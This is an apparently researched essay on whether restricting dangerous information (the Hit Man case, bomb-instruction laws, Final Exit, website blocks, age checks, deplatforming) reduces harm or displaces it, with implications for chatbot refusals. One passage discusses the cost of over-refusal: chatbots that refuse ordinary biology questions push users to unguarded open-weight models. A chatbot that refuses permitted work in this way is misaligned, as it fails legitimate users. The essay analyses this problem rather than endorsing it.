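A lawsuit against a publisher came closer to removing a manual from sale. In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired Perry to kill them so that he would inherit the boy's settlement money. About a year before the murders, Perry had ordered *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from Paladin Press, a Colorado company whose books also appear in the Justice Department's report. The victims' families sued Paladin and pointed to many similarities between the book's advice and what Perry had done.

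For the purposes of the legal argument, Paladin conceded that it had meant the book to help criminals and had known that some would use it to plan murders, but argued that the First Amendment still protected it. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court disagreed and allowed the case to go to trial, relying partly on the Justice Department's analysis. The parties settled in May 1999. Paladin's insurers paid the families several million dollars, and the company stopped selling the book and handed over its remaining copies.

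The families had stopped the sale of the book, but the text was soon on the internet, where anyone could read it free without having to order it by mail. This looks like the displacement that critics predict, and it may have made the text easier to get. Nobody knows whether it led to more murders, because there is no count of killings that drew on *Hit Man*, before or after 1999, beyond the three that led to the lawsuit. The lawsuit may still have deterred other publishers, who now knew that a similar book could cost them millions. Any manuals they turned down would not appear in anyone's records.

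### Laws that ignore the medium

Senator Feinstein's 1995 proposal covered distributing bomb-making information "by any means", though it is usually remembered as an attempt to clean up the internet. The Senate passed it unanimously, but negotiators from the two houses replaced it with an order for a study. Senator Joseph Biden tried to restore it and lost 51 to 48. The Senate passed the proposal again in 1996, and negotiators removed it again.

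The Justice Department's study revived the idea by explaining which cases existing law missed. Prosecutors could charge someone with aiding a crime only if another person had committed it, and conspiracy required an agreement. An older law against teaching people to use explosives applied only to civil disorders involving at least three people. The department also warned that the Constitution would not allow a general ban on publishing truthful information, and Feinstein did not want to prosecute the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The department recommended punishing people who spread instructions either intending them to be used in a crime or knowing that a particular recipient planned to use them in one.

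Congress adopted that approach in 1999 as 18 U.S.C. 842(p). As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* explains, the law covers instruction in making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and applies only if the person giving it intends a crime or knows that the recipient plans one. It applies equally to pamphlets, emails and lectures. In 2019 prosecutors used it against Jarrett Smith, an American soldier who had sent bomb instructions over social media, which barely existed when Congress passed the law.

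The law is narrow enough to protect encyclopedias, but this also leaves most sources of dangerous information untouched. A publisher who sells a manual to strangers usually doesn't know what any of them plans, and neither does a company whose chatbot answers a question asked without explanation. Semafor's judgement that the law had little effect is therefore plausible, at least for access, which the law was not designed to eliminate.

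Britain took a broader approach by targeting readers. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. A 2019 amendment extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from ten years to fifteen. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused planned an attack. Having a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is a defence.

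Someone who leaves a chatbot for a printed manual is still subject to section 58, which is the law's main advantage over a rule that covers only the newest technology. It also lets police arrest people before they have made anything. But it deters only those who know about it and fear being caught, and the police can hardly know who is reading an old paperback at home. Its breadth is also a drawback. Josh Walker, a student who had fought against Islamic State in Syria, stood trial in 2017 for having part of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which he said he had printed for a role-playing game. The jury acquitted him. Convictions under section 58 show that police find people with forbidden manuals, but not how many attacks the law has prevented or how many readers it has scared off.

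These laws and AI misuse controls could work together. A refusal makes one channel harder to use without anyone having to judge the user's guilt. A law such as section 58 makes every channel riskier but does little to make any of them harder to use. Some newer AI statutes also exempt information that is already public, which again raises the question of what to compare a chatbot's answer with.

### Final Exit

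The best figures on harm concern a book that nobody suppressed, Derek Humphry's 1991 bestseller *Final Exit*, a guide to suicide for people with terminal illnesses. *Increase in Suicide by Asphyxiation in New York City*, a 1993 paper by Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues, compared suicides in the city before and after the book's publication. Deaths by a method that the book recommended rose substantially in the following year, but suicides by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

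A national study, *Increase in fatal suicidal poisonings and suffocations* (1994), found much the same. Between 1990 and 1991, deaths by one of the book's two recommended methods rose 30.8%, from 334 to 437. Deaths in the wider category that included the other method rose 5.4%, from 3,143 to 3,314. The total number of suicides nationwide did not change.

The obvious interpretation is that people who would have killed themselves anyway used the book's methods instead of others, so the number of suicides did not change. If so, critics of information controls have a point, because if the book had been removed, its readers would just have used other methods.

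The figures don't quite support that conclusion. The two national increases come to 274 deaths, when about 31,000 Americans a year died by suicide. Chance alone can easily change that yearly total by a couple of hundred. If all 274 deaths had been additional, the total would have risen by less than 1%, and if all had been substitutions, deaths by other methods would have fallen by about 1%, so neither change would have stood out. The researchers claimed only that the data supported but did not prove an influence on the choice of method. The New York study had the same problem with a much smaller population.

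Later evidence from Germany looks less like substitution. *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?* (2017) examined 11 categories of method after a long decline in suicides ended. Between 2007 and 2015, deaths in the category that the researchers suspected online information was promoting rose by about 14% a year. Most other categories held steady or rose, and only one fell for part of the period. If people had only been switching methods, deaths in other categories should have fallen to match. However, the study followed trends and did not compare people who had read the information with people who hadn't, so something else may have increased deaths from several methods at once.

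The coal-gas case, where total suicides did fall, is compatible with these results. Gas had accounted for enough British suicides to affect the national total, whereas *Final Exit* affected far fewer people. Many of them had bought a book on the subject, so they were probably more determined than people who used the nearest means in a crisis, and more likely to find another method if the book had not existed.

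### Failures leave better records

People remember the *Progressive* case because the secret got out. When an author abandons a manual or an editor quietly rejects one, there is no court case and nobody writes about it. Judging censorship only by the cases that remain visible is a form of *survivorship bias*, and it makes censorship look less effective than it was.

Even the careful work on the Index has some of this bias. Becker and colleagues included only authors with at least 25 editions somewhere in Europe, so their data omit writers whom the censors silenced early. Their results for Spain show how successful censorship can look like a failure. The Spanish list of 1551 had little measurable effect, probably because the Inquisition, founded in 1478, had already made printers wary. Spanish presses had hardly ever printed the ten leading Protestant authors, so the new list had almost nothing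 to reduce.

Governments also tend to act when a text is already spreading or has just frightened people, which is when a restriction is least likely to work. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb, weeks before the Senate debated Feinstein's proposal.

Police records are biased in the opposite direction. The Justice Department's cases came from investigations, so they include people who read a manual and then did something that attracted attention. They omit people who read one and lost interest, and people who wanted one but gave up when they couldn't find it. Nobody knows how large either group is, but counting the first would make manuals look less dangerous, and counting the second would make restrictions look more useful.

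These cases are also only a partial guide to chatbots. After a newspaper had printed the classified letter, or someone had posted *Hit Man*, every later reader could have the whole text. A dangerous answer from a chatbot can spread in the same way, but the chatbot's ability to answer further questions does not spread with it. Someone who reads another person's saved conversation cannot ask what went wrong with their own attempt, and a company can keep refusing that help after an earlier answer has leaked. Once a developer releases a model's weights, however, anyone can copy that ability too, and withdrawing the model would be about as ineffective as withdrawing *Hit Man* was.

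## What happened when websites, search terms and services were blocked

When a government or company blocks part of the internet, researchers can often see within weeks how many people gave up and where some of the others went, because websites, app stores and search engines automatically record what their users do. Hardly any such records exist for sixteenth-century readers who couldn't find a forbidden book. Most of the people blocked online wanted photographs, films or pornography rather than weapons, but the online data are still the best available measure of how often blocked people try something else.

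### A lost habit and an unwanted tool

On September 29, 2014, the third day of large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. People on the mainland could still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, used location-tagged posts to see who was still using it. The average number of people in the sample posting from the mainland each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about half of the users behaved as Roberts's theory of friction predicts.

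The other half carried on, and many of them must have acquired a VPN to do so. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. The people who carried on tended to be those who had received the most likes and comments before the block.

People who got a VPN to keep using Instagram after China blocked it could also reach every other blocked site. On the day of the block, the number of new Twitter accounts created in mainland China jumped by more than 600%, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. There was no such jump in Hong Kong, where the protests were taking place but Instagram was not blocked, so news of the protests is unlikely to explain it. Nearly 80% of the accounts that the newcomers first followed concerned entertainment or sport, but views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose sharply, including pages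 on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a *gateway effect*. It differs from the Streisand effect, in which censoring something makes people more interested in it, because interest in Instagram did not rise. The block reduced use of Instagram and increased use of more political sites.

People who tag their location are not typical users, and some who stopped posting may have kept viewing others' pictures. The Wikipedia figures cover readers worldwide. Even so, the sudden changes on a single day are hard to explain without the block.

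A field experiment in Beijing seems to suggest otherwise. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found that free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead students to look for politically sensitive information. Between 2015 and 2017, they randomly assigned about 1,400 university students either to keep their censored access or to receive a free tool for bypassing censorship. About half of those who received only the tool activated it, and as a group they spent almost no time on foreign news sites.

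Other students received the tool and some encouragement, including about $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of The New York Times. They were 14 percentage points more likely to activate the tool. After four months of encouragement, when the payments had ended, these students still spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students with access alone. By the end of the experiment, 23% of the students who had newly gained access were paying $4.50 a month to keep it. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too."

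The two studies are compatible because Instagram's users had lost a service they used every day, while the Beijing students had gained access to something they had never missed. Few people in mainland China used Twitter after five years of blocking. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that only about 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on it on a given day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong. Demand can also rise without a new block. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that this happened when the pandemic made people follow the news more closely.

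A chatbot user who asks for dangerous information falls between these cases. The request shows some demand, which the Beijing students lacked, but a person who has never received such an answer has no habit for a refusal to disrupt. A company that builds refusals into a new model is therefore less likely to send people elsewhere than one that suddenly removes an ability its customers rely on, or a government that shuts down a whole service, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023.

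The gateway effect also suggests a risk in refusing harmless requests. A biologist whose ordinary questions keep getting refused has a good reason to install an open-weight model, which can then be used for any other question. Most biologists will never ask it anything dangerous, but broad refusals could lead many people to use unguarded systems when a narrow refusal would have affected only a few. The Instagram case is a reason to study this effect in chatbots, where no study has measured it.

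### One pirate site or fifty-three

British court orders gave researchers a rare chance to compare weak and strong versions of the same control. The courts ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site, in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied all three waves using browsing records from a company that pays people to let it track them. Because the orders covered almost everyone in Britain, there was no unaffected group, so the study compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, before and after each wave.

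If blocking The Pirate Bay alone brought people back to legal services, the effect lasted no more than a month. The site's heavier users turned to VPNs and to other sites for torrents, the small files that let people download from one another. By the study's estimate, a person who had visited The Pirate Bay 100 times a month used other torrent sites about 25% more than they would have without the block.

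Not all of the piracy appears to have moved to other sites. The group of heaviest users averaged 231 visits a month to The Pirate Bay before the block and 12 afterwards, while their visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. Including cyberlockers (file-storage sites), their recorded visits to pirate sites fell from about 327 a month to 126. However, someone can download one film or ten in a single visit, and the count may have missed copies of The Pirate Bay at new addresses. The change from spring to summer may also have affected the number of visits.

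The two larger waves worked better. After the 2013 blocks, affected users visited paid streaming services such as Netflix about 8% more than they otherwise would have. After the 2014 blocks, which Danaher and colleagues could study using individual records of 24,620 people, the increase was 7% to 12%. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 88%. People who had visited those sites 10 to 50 times a month also cut their visits to unblocked pirate sites, from 47 a month to 25. Heavier users were already leaving those sites slightly faster than others before the block, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about how much of this fall the block caused.

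Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding and learning to use a new site. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another, but may not after losing dozens. Fear of the law is a less likely explanation, because in 2013 visits to cyberlockers fell while visits to torrent sites did not. Many of the blocked sites were directories of links to cyberlockers, so blocking them made files on cyberlockers in particular harder to find.

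The waves of blocking came at different times, which weakens the comparison between blocking one site and blocking many. Netflix had opened in Britain only a few months before the first block and was much better established by the third. The study also followed people for only three months after each wave. The research centre that produced the study receives gifts from the American film industry's trade association, although the researchers say they worked without outside control.

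Even the successful blocks added little legal viewing. Visits to legal services rose by 7% to 12%, or one extra visit per person every four to six months, so people did not replace most of their lost piracy with the services the study tracked. They may have bought DVDs, watched television or done something else with the time.

A refusal by one AI company resembles the block on The Pirate Bay, because the user probably knows of another chatbot. Similar refusals by all the leading companies would resemble the later waves of blocks. But people who gave up piracy had a safe, legal way to watch much the same thing, such as Netflix, while someone who wants to make a weapon has no such substitute. That could make the person search for longer or give up.

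### Searches for child abuse material

In July 2013 the British prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to act against child abuse images. The companies removed such material from their search indexes, filtered results and showed warnings to people whose queries suggested they were looking for it. *Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) tracked 72 English-language queries closely associated with the material. By the summer of 2014 their volume on Google had fallen by 67%, while searches for adult pornography had stayed level, so a general decline in searches for sexual material can't explain the fall.

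Steel looked for displacement on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar controls. Searches there did not rise or fall. This is good evidence that users did not move in large numbers from Google to the most obvious uncontrolled rival, which was free and no harder to use.

Some people were already using Yandex to search for child abuse material. A Yandex search from the United States was 33 times as likely to concern such material as the site's overall use would predict. Steel inferred that these people had found Yandex before the restrictions and stayed there. If so, Google and Microsoft may have deterred mostly the less determined people, while the more determined were searching on a site that neither company could affect.

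Steel acknowledged that the study could not detect moves to file-sharing networks or to hidden websites that conceal their visitors' identities. People who search for this material also change their vocabulary often, and roughly a fifth of the most popular terms had changed since 2009. Some of the missing searches may therefore have continued using terms that were not on the list.

The fall began in July 2013, when the prime minister's demand made international news, but the companies did not announce the full set of measures until November, so publicity may have frightened people before most of the filters were working. If so, a chatbot refusal that gets no publicity might have less effect than Google's restrictions did, though a warning that mentions the law might have some of the same effect.

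Steel measured searches, not images viewed or children harmed. Viewing could have fallen by less than the 67% drop in searches if the people who stopped searching had saved the addresses they needed. It could also have fallen by more, since Google had removed results that the remaining searchers would once have found.

### Age checks in American states

Since January 2023 Louisiana has required websites with a substantial share of pornography to verify that visitors are adults. By January 2026, 25 states had active laws of this kind, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The laws produced an unusually clear test because the two largest sites reacted differently. Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana and withdrew from nearly every other state that passed a law. XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, carried on as before.

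Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data and a method called synthetic control to estimate how the laws changed searches. The method combines states without a law into an artificial comparison state whose searches followed the same path as those in the state being studied before its law took effect. Any gap between the two afterward is the estimate of the law's effect.

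Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than they would have been without the laws. Searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher, for VPNs 23.6% higher and for the word "porn" 4.3% higher. The researchers had registered their predictions and main method in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. They also reran the analysis in hundreds of other reasonable ways and nearly always found changes in the same direction, though VPN searches were the least consistent. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, has the same main figures.

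The 48.1% rise in searches for XVideos made up for only about a third of the 51% fall in searches for Pornhub, because Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches. The two sites had about 40% of the market, so people may also have moved to others that the study did not follow. Some of those who searched for a VPN presumably used it to go back to Pornhub, though a person who looks up a VPN may never install one, and people install them for many other reasons.

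Searches are a fair guide to visits in this case, because worldwide searches for each site rose and fell closely with its traffic over five years, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84. But search data don't show the searcher's age, which matters because the laws aim to protect children. A teenager who gave up would look the same in the data as an adult who did not want to upload a driving licence. The laws may have protected children better than the totals suggest if most of the people who moved to XVideos were adults, or much worse if most were teenagers.

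Louisiana's results weakly suggest that the type of barrier matters. Its system let people prove their age without revealing much else, and Pornhub stayed open there. Searches for Pornhub still fell by about as much as elsewhere, but the rise in VPN searches was small, brief and statistically indistinguishable from zero. People may go to more trouble to get round a site's closure than an age check, but one state is too few to be sure.

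### Britain and Australia

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that allow material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, as well as pornography, to keep it from children with effective age checks. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the act, counts more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The ten most popular pornography sites and most of the top hundred now check ages. These figures show that companies acted, but not how many children gave up, because the count includes adults who passed a check.

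Traffic estimates give a better idea of what users did. Briefly's *UK porn traffic down since beginning of age checks* reports Ofcom figures in which Pornhub's British visitors fell to 7.2 million, 36% fewer than in August 2024. Visits to XVideos fell by 27%. The number of people using VPNs rose from 650,000 to more than 1.4 million in mid-August 2025, then fell to about 900,000. TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act* reports that Ofcom took its VPN data from Apptopia, a firm that analyses app use, so the VPN figures are commercial estimates. They suggest that much, but not all, of the increase in VPN use was temporary.

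XVideos gained searches in American states where it ignored the law and lost visitors in Britain, where its main competitors were checking ages too. Searches and visitor numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference fits the piracy results, which showed that when a control covers only some of the popular sites, the others gain. Ofcom found that some British sites without age checks had become more popular, and almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no checks.

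Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14, and 8% of those who were online visited a pornography service. Half of these children reached only sites with age checks, and 87% of their visits lasted less than 30 seconds. The software could not detect whether a child had seen anything. The totals in Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement* also exclude one child who accounted for more than half of the children's time on these sites. Excluding such an extreme case better represents the typical child but understates total exposure.

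Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports that, in surveys, the share of children who said they had met a highly effective check when asked for their age rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026. Ofcom thinks that few children get round the checks but warns that some may not admit it. None of these British figures is a causal estimate like the one for the American states, because they describe Britain before and after the rules without a comparable country to show what would have happened anyway.

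Australia went further in December 2025 by requiring large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Counts of closed accounts can show whether the platforms obeyed, but not whether children stopped using social media, because a child may open another account with a false age, borrow a parent's or move to a smaller app. Researchers can ask about this in surveys, but children who have broken the rule have a reason to deny it. The rule's effect is also harder to estimate than in the United States, because it applied to the whole country at once and left no Australian states for comparison. Britain announced similar restrictions in June 2026 and expects them to take effect in spring 2027.

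### Where people moved and where they stopped

| Control | Use of the blocked channel | Signs of movement elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| China blocks Instagram, 2014 | Daily posters down 47% | Surge in VPN downloads and new Twitter accounts |
| Britain blocks The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Visits down 80% to 95% | More use of VPNs and other torrent sites |
| Britain blocks 53 pirate sites, 2014 | Visits down 88% | Legal streaming up 7% to 12%, no clear change in VPN use |
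| Google and Microsoft restrict searches for child abuse material, 2013 | Searches on Google down 67% | No rise on Yandex |
| American states require age checks, from 2023 | Searches for Pornhub down 51% | Searches for XVideos up 48%, for VPNs up 24% |
| Britain requires age checks, 2025 | Pornhub visitors down 36% | VPN use up, then partly back down |

None of these figures measures the share of blocked people who switched, because no study tracked where every blocked person went next. The researchers could detect movement only to the places they monitored, so the figures understate switching. But where they could compare the gain elsewhere with the loss from blocking, the observed gain was much smaller. If everyone had switched, as the critics' argument assumes, the obvious alternatives should have had far more traffic.

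How widely a control applied had the most consistent effect. People moved to other sites when a control did not cover a popular rival, and moved less when it covered many sites. This suggests that rules shared across AI companies would prevent more harm than the same rules at a single company, though the growing supply of open-weight models would make shared rules less effective.

Habit also affected whether people got around a block. Keen Instagram users and heavy users of The Pirate Bay went to some trouble to keep using those services, while Beijing students mostly ignored free access to foreign news they had never read. Curiosity about a dangerous subject will often be as weak as the students' interest. But someone who has worked on a plan with a chatbot for weeks is more like a regular Instagram user, and a sudden account ban might send them straight to another service.

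Having an easy alternative helped people switch, but it was not always enough. XVideos was as easy to use as Pornhub and gained a great deal, but Yandex was also easy to use and showed no visible gain from Google's restrictions. Fear of arrest may explain the difference, or the people willing to use Yandex may already have been using it.

People who switched in these cases also lost less than a chatbot user would. A film is the same on a second pirate site, and someone who moves from Pornhub to XVideos needs no extra help to use what is there. Each person who moved could therefore get nearly everything the control was meant to withhold. Someone who leaves a chatbot for a search engine loses the chatbot's help, so the same amount of switching would undo less of the control's effect. People who search for an alternative also do not necessarily find one or use it to hurt anyone.

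## Where banned communities and speakers went

*Deplatforming* is when a social media company bans a forum or a prominent speaker. The people affected often know one another and can agree on where to go next, while most people who lose access to a pirate site or a search engine have to find a replacement by themselves. Researchers can measure a ban's effects on the platform that imposed it, on the platforms people moved to, or across all of them. Testing the critics' claim that controls only move harm around requires measuring the combined effect, which few researchers have tried to do.

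### Reddit's bans

In the summer of 2015, the discussion site Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum of over 150,000 subscribers where members mocked overweight people, and a smaller racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues paired each regular of these forums with another Reddit user who had a similar account age, number of posts and score from other users. After the ban, about 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate regulars stopped posting anywhere on Reddit, compared with 10% of their counterparts. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. Members immediately set up replacement forums, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks. Hateful language did not significantly increase in the forums where former members became more active.

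The ban worked for Reddit, but the 80% drop overstates how much people changed their behavior. The researchers defined hate speech by words typical of the banned forums, and their pre-ban figures included posts made there. Closing the forums would have lowered the count even if everyone had kept writing as before elsewhere on Reddit.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, avoided this problem when they studied a larger ban. In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 forums for hateful content but left their users' accounts open. Outside the banned forums, those users wrote about 20% fewer slurs than before, relative to other Reddit users. The people who had spent the most time in the banned forums commented more in the rest of Reddit, by 5% or 10% (the paper gives both figures), and spent the first few weeks trying forums that were new to them. They also replied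 to one another unusually often, probably to discuss the ban, but only for about a week, so they do not seem to have rebuilt their old communities on Reddit.

Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2024) studied the same closures in *The Great Ban* and reported that 15.6% of affected users left Reddit. Those who remained became 6.6% less toxic on average, although 5% of users became far more toxic. However, Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no difference in dropout rates between users of the banned forums and everyone else, so much of the 15.6% may be ordinary turnover.

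None of this shows what the people who left did next. According to the BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*, the researchers on the 2015 study said that the ban had made the trolls "someone else's problem" and probably had not made the internet less hateful. Some moved to Voat, a near copy of Reddit with few rules. In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, Ahmed (2026) counted 180 posts and comments in Voat's counterpart to r/fatpeoplehate in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after it.

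The surge on Voat was small compared with what Reddit lost. Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts made on r/fatpeoplehate between January 2015 and the ban in June, or about 7,500 a day. The Voat version averaged about 520 a day, roughly 7% as many. The two counts come from different datasets, so the percentage is approximate. Ahmed warns that a surge on Voat does not prove that particular people moved there from Reddit.

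Believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory were harder to disperse. After Reddit banned their forum r/GreatAwakening in 2018, activity in its Voat counterpart rose from 3,727 posts and comments in 90 days to 36,051. Ahmed cites Monti and colleagues, who found that this community was more likely than r/fatpeoplehate to rebuild its old social ties on Voat. When Voat shut down, roughly half of its QAnon users moved to another site.

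The move can also affect people who had nothing to do with the ban, and a study of Reddit alone would miss this effect. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) notes that Voat already had forums about games and technology, and that newcomers who arrive in large numbers may change a community's norms instead of adopting them.

### Two communities with their own websites

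The moderators of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, prepared for a ban by building a backup website in 2019 and advertising it on Reddit. Many members moved there in February 2020, after Reddit stopped most of them from posting. A leading member of r/Incels, a forum for men who feel shut out of relationships, started a replacement site when Reddit banned the forum in November 2017. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

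Both communities shrank after they moved, even though their leaders had made moving as easy as they could. Daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. In the four months before the moves, 80,002 people posted in r/The_Donald and 18,088 in r/Incels. In the four months after, 38,510 and 2,270 people posted on the new sites. Even if all of them came from Reddit, at most 48% of The_Donald's posters and 13% of Incels' posters followed their community to its new site. These are probably the closest figures in this research to the share of users who switched. They leave out people who went elsewhere, such as to r/Braincels, another Reddit forum that reportedly grew after the Incels ban.

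The new sites also attracted fewer newcomers, presumably because Reddit had shown the forums to people who were browsing for something else. The daily number of newcomers to The_Donald fell by about 30%. For Incels, the estimated fall was larger than the average daily number of newcomers before the ban, which is possible only because the researchers measured the fall against a rising trend.

The average number of posts per person rose on both new sites because less active members had not moved to them, so the rise doesn't show that the bans made members more committed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched usernames from before and after the move, finding 8,651 people for The_Donald and 286 for Incels, about 20% and 13% of the new sites' users. Most of the matches for The_Donald are probably correct, because its new site had let people reserve their Reddit names. The matched users had been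 unusually active on Reddit and typically posted less after the move, by about 43% for The_Donald and 31% for Incels. The method misses anyone who changed names, and those people may have behaved differently.

The researchers also looked for signs of radicalisation. They used software that rates how toxic a post is, and counted words such as "we" and "they" to see how strongly members identified with their own side. The toxic share of The_Donald's posts about its favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, rose by about 42% right after the move. The matched users became more toxic too, so the departure of milder members does not fully explain the rise. Toxicity among Incels did not change significantly.

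If the 42% applied to all of The_Donald's posts, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen by about a third, because there were far fewer posts. But a smaller, angrier group could be more dangerous than a larger, milder one, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they cannot tell which is worse.

### Kiwi Farms

The campaign against Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment, is the best-documented attempt by many companies to remove one community. In August 2022 a member sent police a false report that led to an armed raid on a Canadian transgender activist. She started a campaign to make Cloudflare stop protecting the forum from attacks meant to overload it. Cloudflare first defended its neutrality, then dropped the forum on September 3. A Russian competitor took over but withdrew two days later. Other companies followed, and eventually several of the world's largest network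 operators refused to carry the forum's traffic.

*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) draws on years of public posts from Kiwi Farms to trace what the forum's members did. The campaign at first brought the forum publicity, with searches for it rising sevenfold and visits to its web addresses briefly doubling. As companies disabled one address after another, visitors moved to the next. By September 18 none of them worked, and members turned to the forum's channels on Telegram, a messaging app. At some points in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum had before the campaign. Chat messages tend to be short, so this doesn't prove that harassment increased, but it suggests that few of the keenest members had lost touch.

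The move to Telegram did not last. Kiwi Farms came back on September 27, went down for another week in October, and came back again. Members quickly returned each time. Lolcow Farm, its main rival, had no significant increase in posts, although it offered much the same kind of gossip and abuse. Kiwi Farms members apparently preferred to wait for their own community.

At the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits were all about half their earlier level. Vu and colleagues defined the core members as the 9% who had written about 80% of the posts, and report that half of the core stayed while 87% of casual users left. But they counted everyone else who had posted since the forum began in 2013 as casual, so someone who wrote one message in 2014 and never came back counts as having left in 2022. The halving of daily activity is therefore a better measure of what the companies achieved.

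Nearly 1,500 newcomers joined the forum after the disruption, replacing members who had left. For their first two weeks, the newcomers' posts scored more than twice as high for toxicity as before the disruption. The forum at one point regained its earlier level of activity, then moved mainly to the dark web, which can be reached only with special software.

The forum survived largely because its owner had copies of everything and kept working on it. He tried new protection services, built his own, used a hosting company he had founded, and announced each new address on Telegram. The campaigners lost interest within weeks. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off a site's services one by one is unlikely to succeed unless someone arrests or otherwise deters the people who run it. They had no data on harassment outside the forum, so nobody knows whether the harm to victims fell by half when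 the number of posts did.

### Speakers and their audiences

Speakers banned from a platform lose their audience there as well as their account. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied prominent users of Gettr, a Twitter imitation popular with the American far right, and compared 454 whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, about five times the share of the others, and they stayed on the site longer. Both groups posted similar material to the same audience. In January 2022 the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr, criticised it and left within days. Many people who could still use Twitter left too, but the banned users who had joined in 2021 did not leave any faster than before.

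A ban therefore seems to make people depend on the alternative still open to them. But the study covers only banned people who joined Gettr, not those who gave up, so it can't be used to estimate what share switched. The two groups may also have differed before the bans. Even a small alternative can matter, though. Mekacher and colleagues found that Brazilian Gettr users became more tightly connected before rioters attacked government buildings in Brasília in January 2023, although this doesn't show that Gettr caused the riot.

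*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) measured a speaker's total audience by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which do not depend on where the speaker now posts. The study covered 165 bans of 101 people and compared each banned person with others whom platforms had not yet banned. Attention rose in the month of the ban and then declined. A year later, searches were 63% lower and Wikipedia views 43% lower than they would otherwise have been. Temporary bans had about the same effect as permanent ones.

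This is some of the strongest evidence that a ban can reduce total interest in a speaker instead of moving it elsewhere. But searches and Wikipedia page views measure casual interest better than devotion, because someone who visits a banned speaker's new website every day doesn't need to look the speaker up.

Two other studies found that bans affected audiences as well as the people banned. Thomas and Wahedi (2023) examined Facebook's removal of the leaders of hate organisations. According to Di Lizia and Shevchenko's summary, the organisations' audiences saw and produced less hateful content afterwards. McCabe and colleagues (2024) studied Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Misinformation on Twitter declined, including among people who had followed the removed accounts, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the decline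 was due to the ban and how much to the attack itself. Both studies measured behaviour only on the platform that imposed the ban, so they don't rule out an increase elsewhere.

Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a far-right social network, after the same attack. According to the 2024 paper by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, two studies showed that Parler's users moved to similar networks such as Gab, and that their total activity on such sites did not fall. This is the clearest case of full displacement in this research. Parler's users had already sought out a platform on the political fringe and knew of others.

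### Why the findings conflict

| Control | Where researchers looked | People affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit closes about 2,000 forums, 2020 | The rest of Reddit | Forum members | About 20% fewer slurs |
| r/The_Donald loses its Reddit forum, 2020 | Its new website | Forum members | Posts down 55%, toxicity up |
| Companies drop Kiwi Farms, 2022 | The forum, Telegram and a rival | Forum members | Forum activity about halved |
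| Amazon drops Parler, 2021 | Other fringe networks | Users of a fringe network | No fall in total activity |
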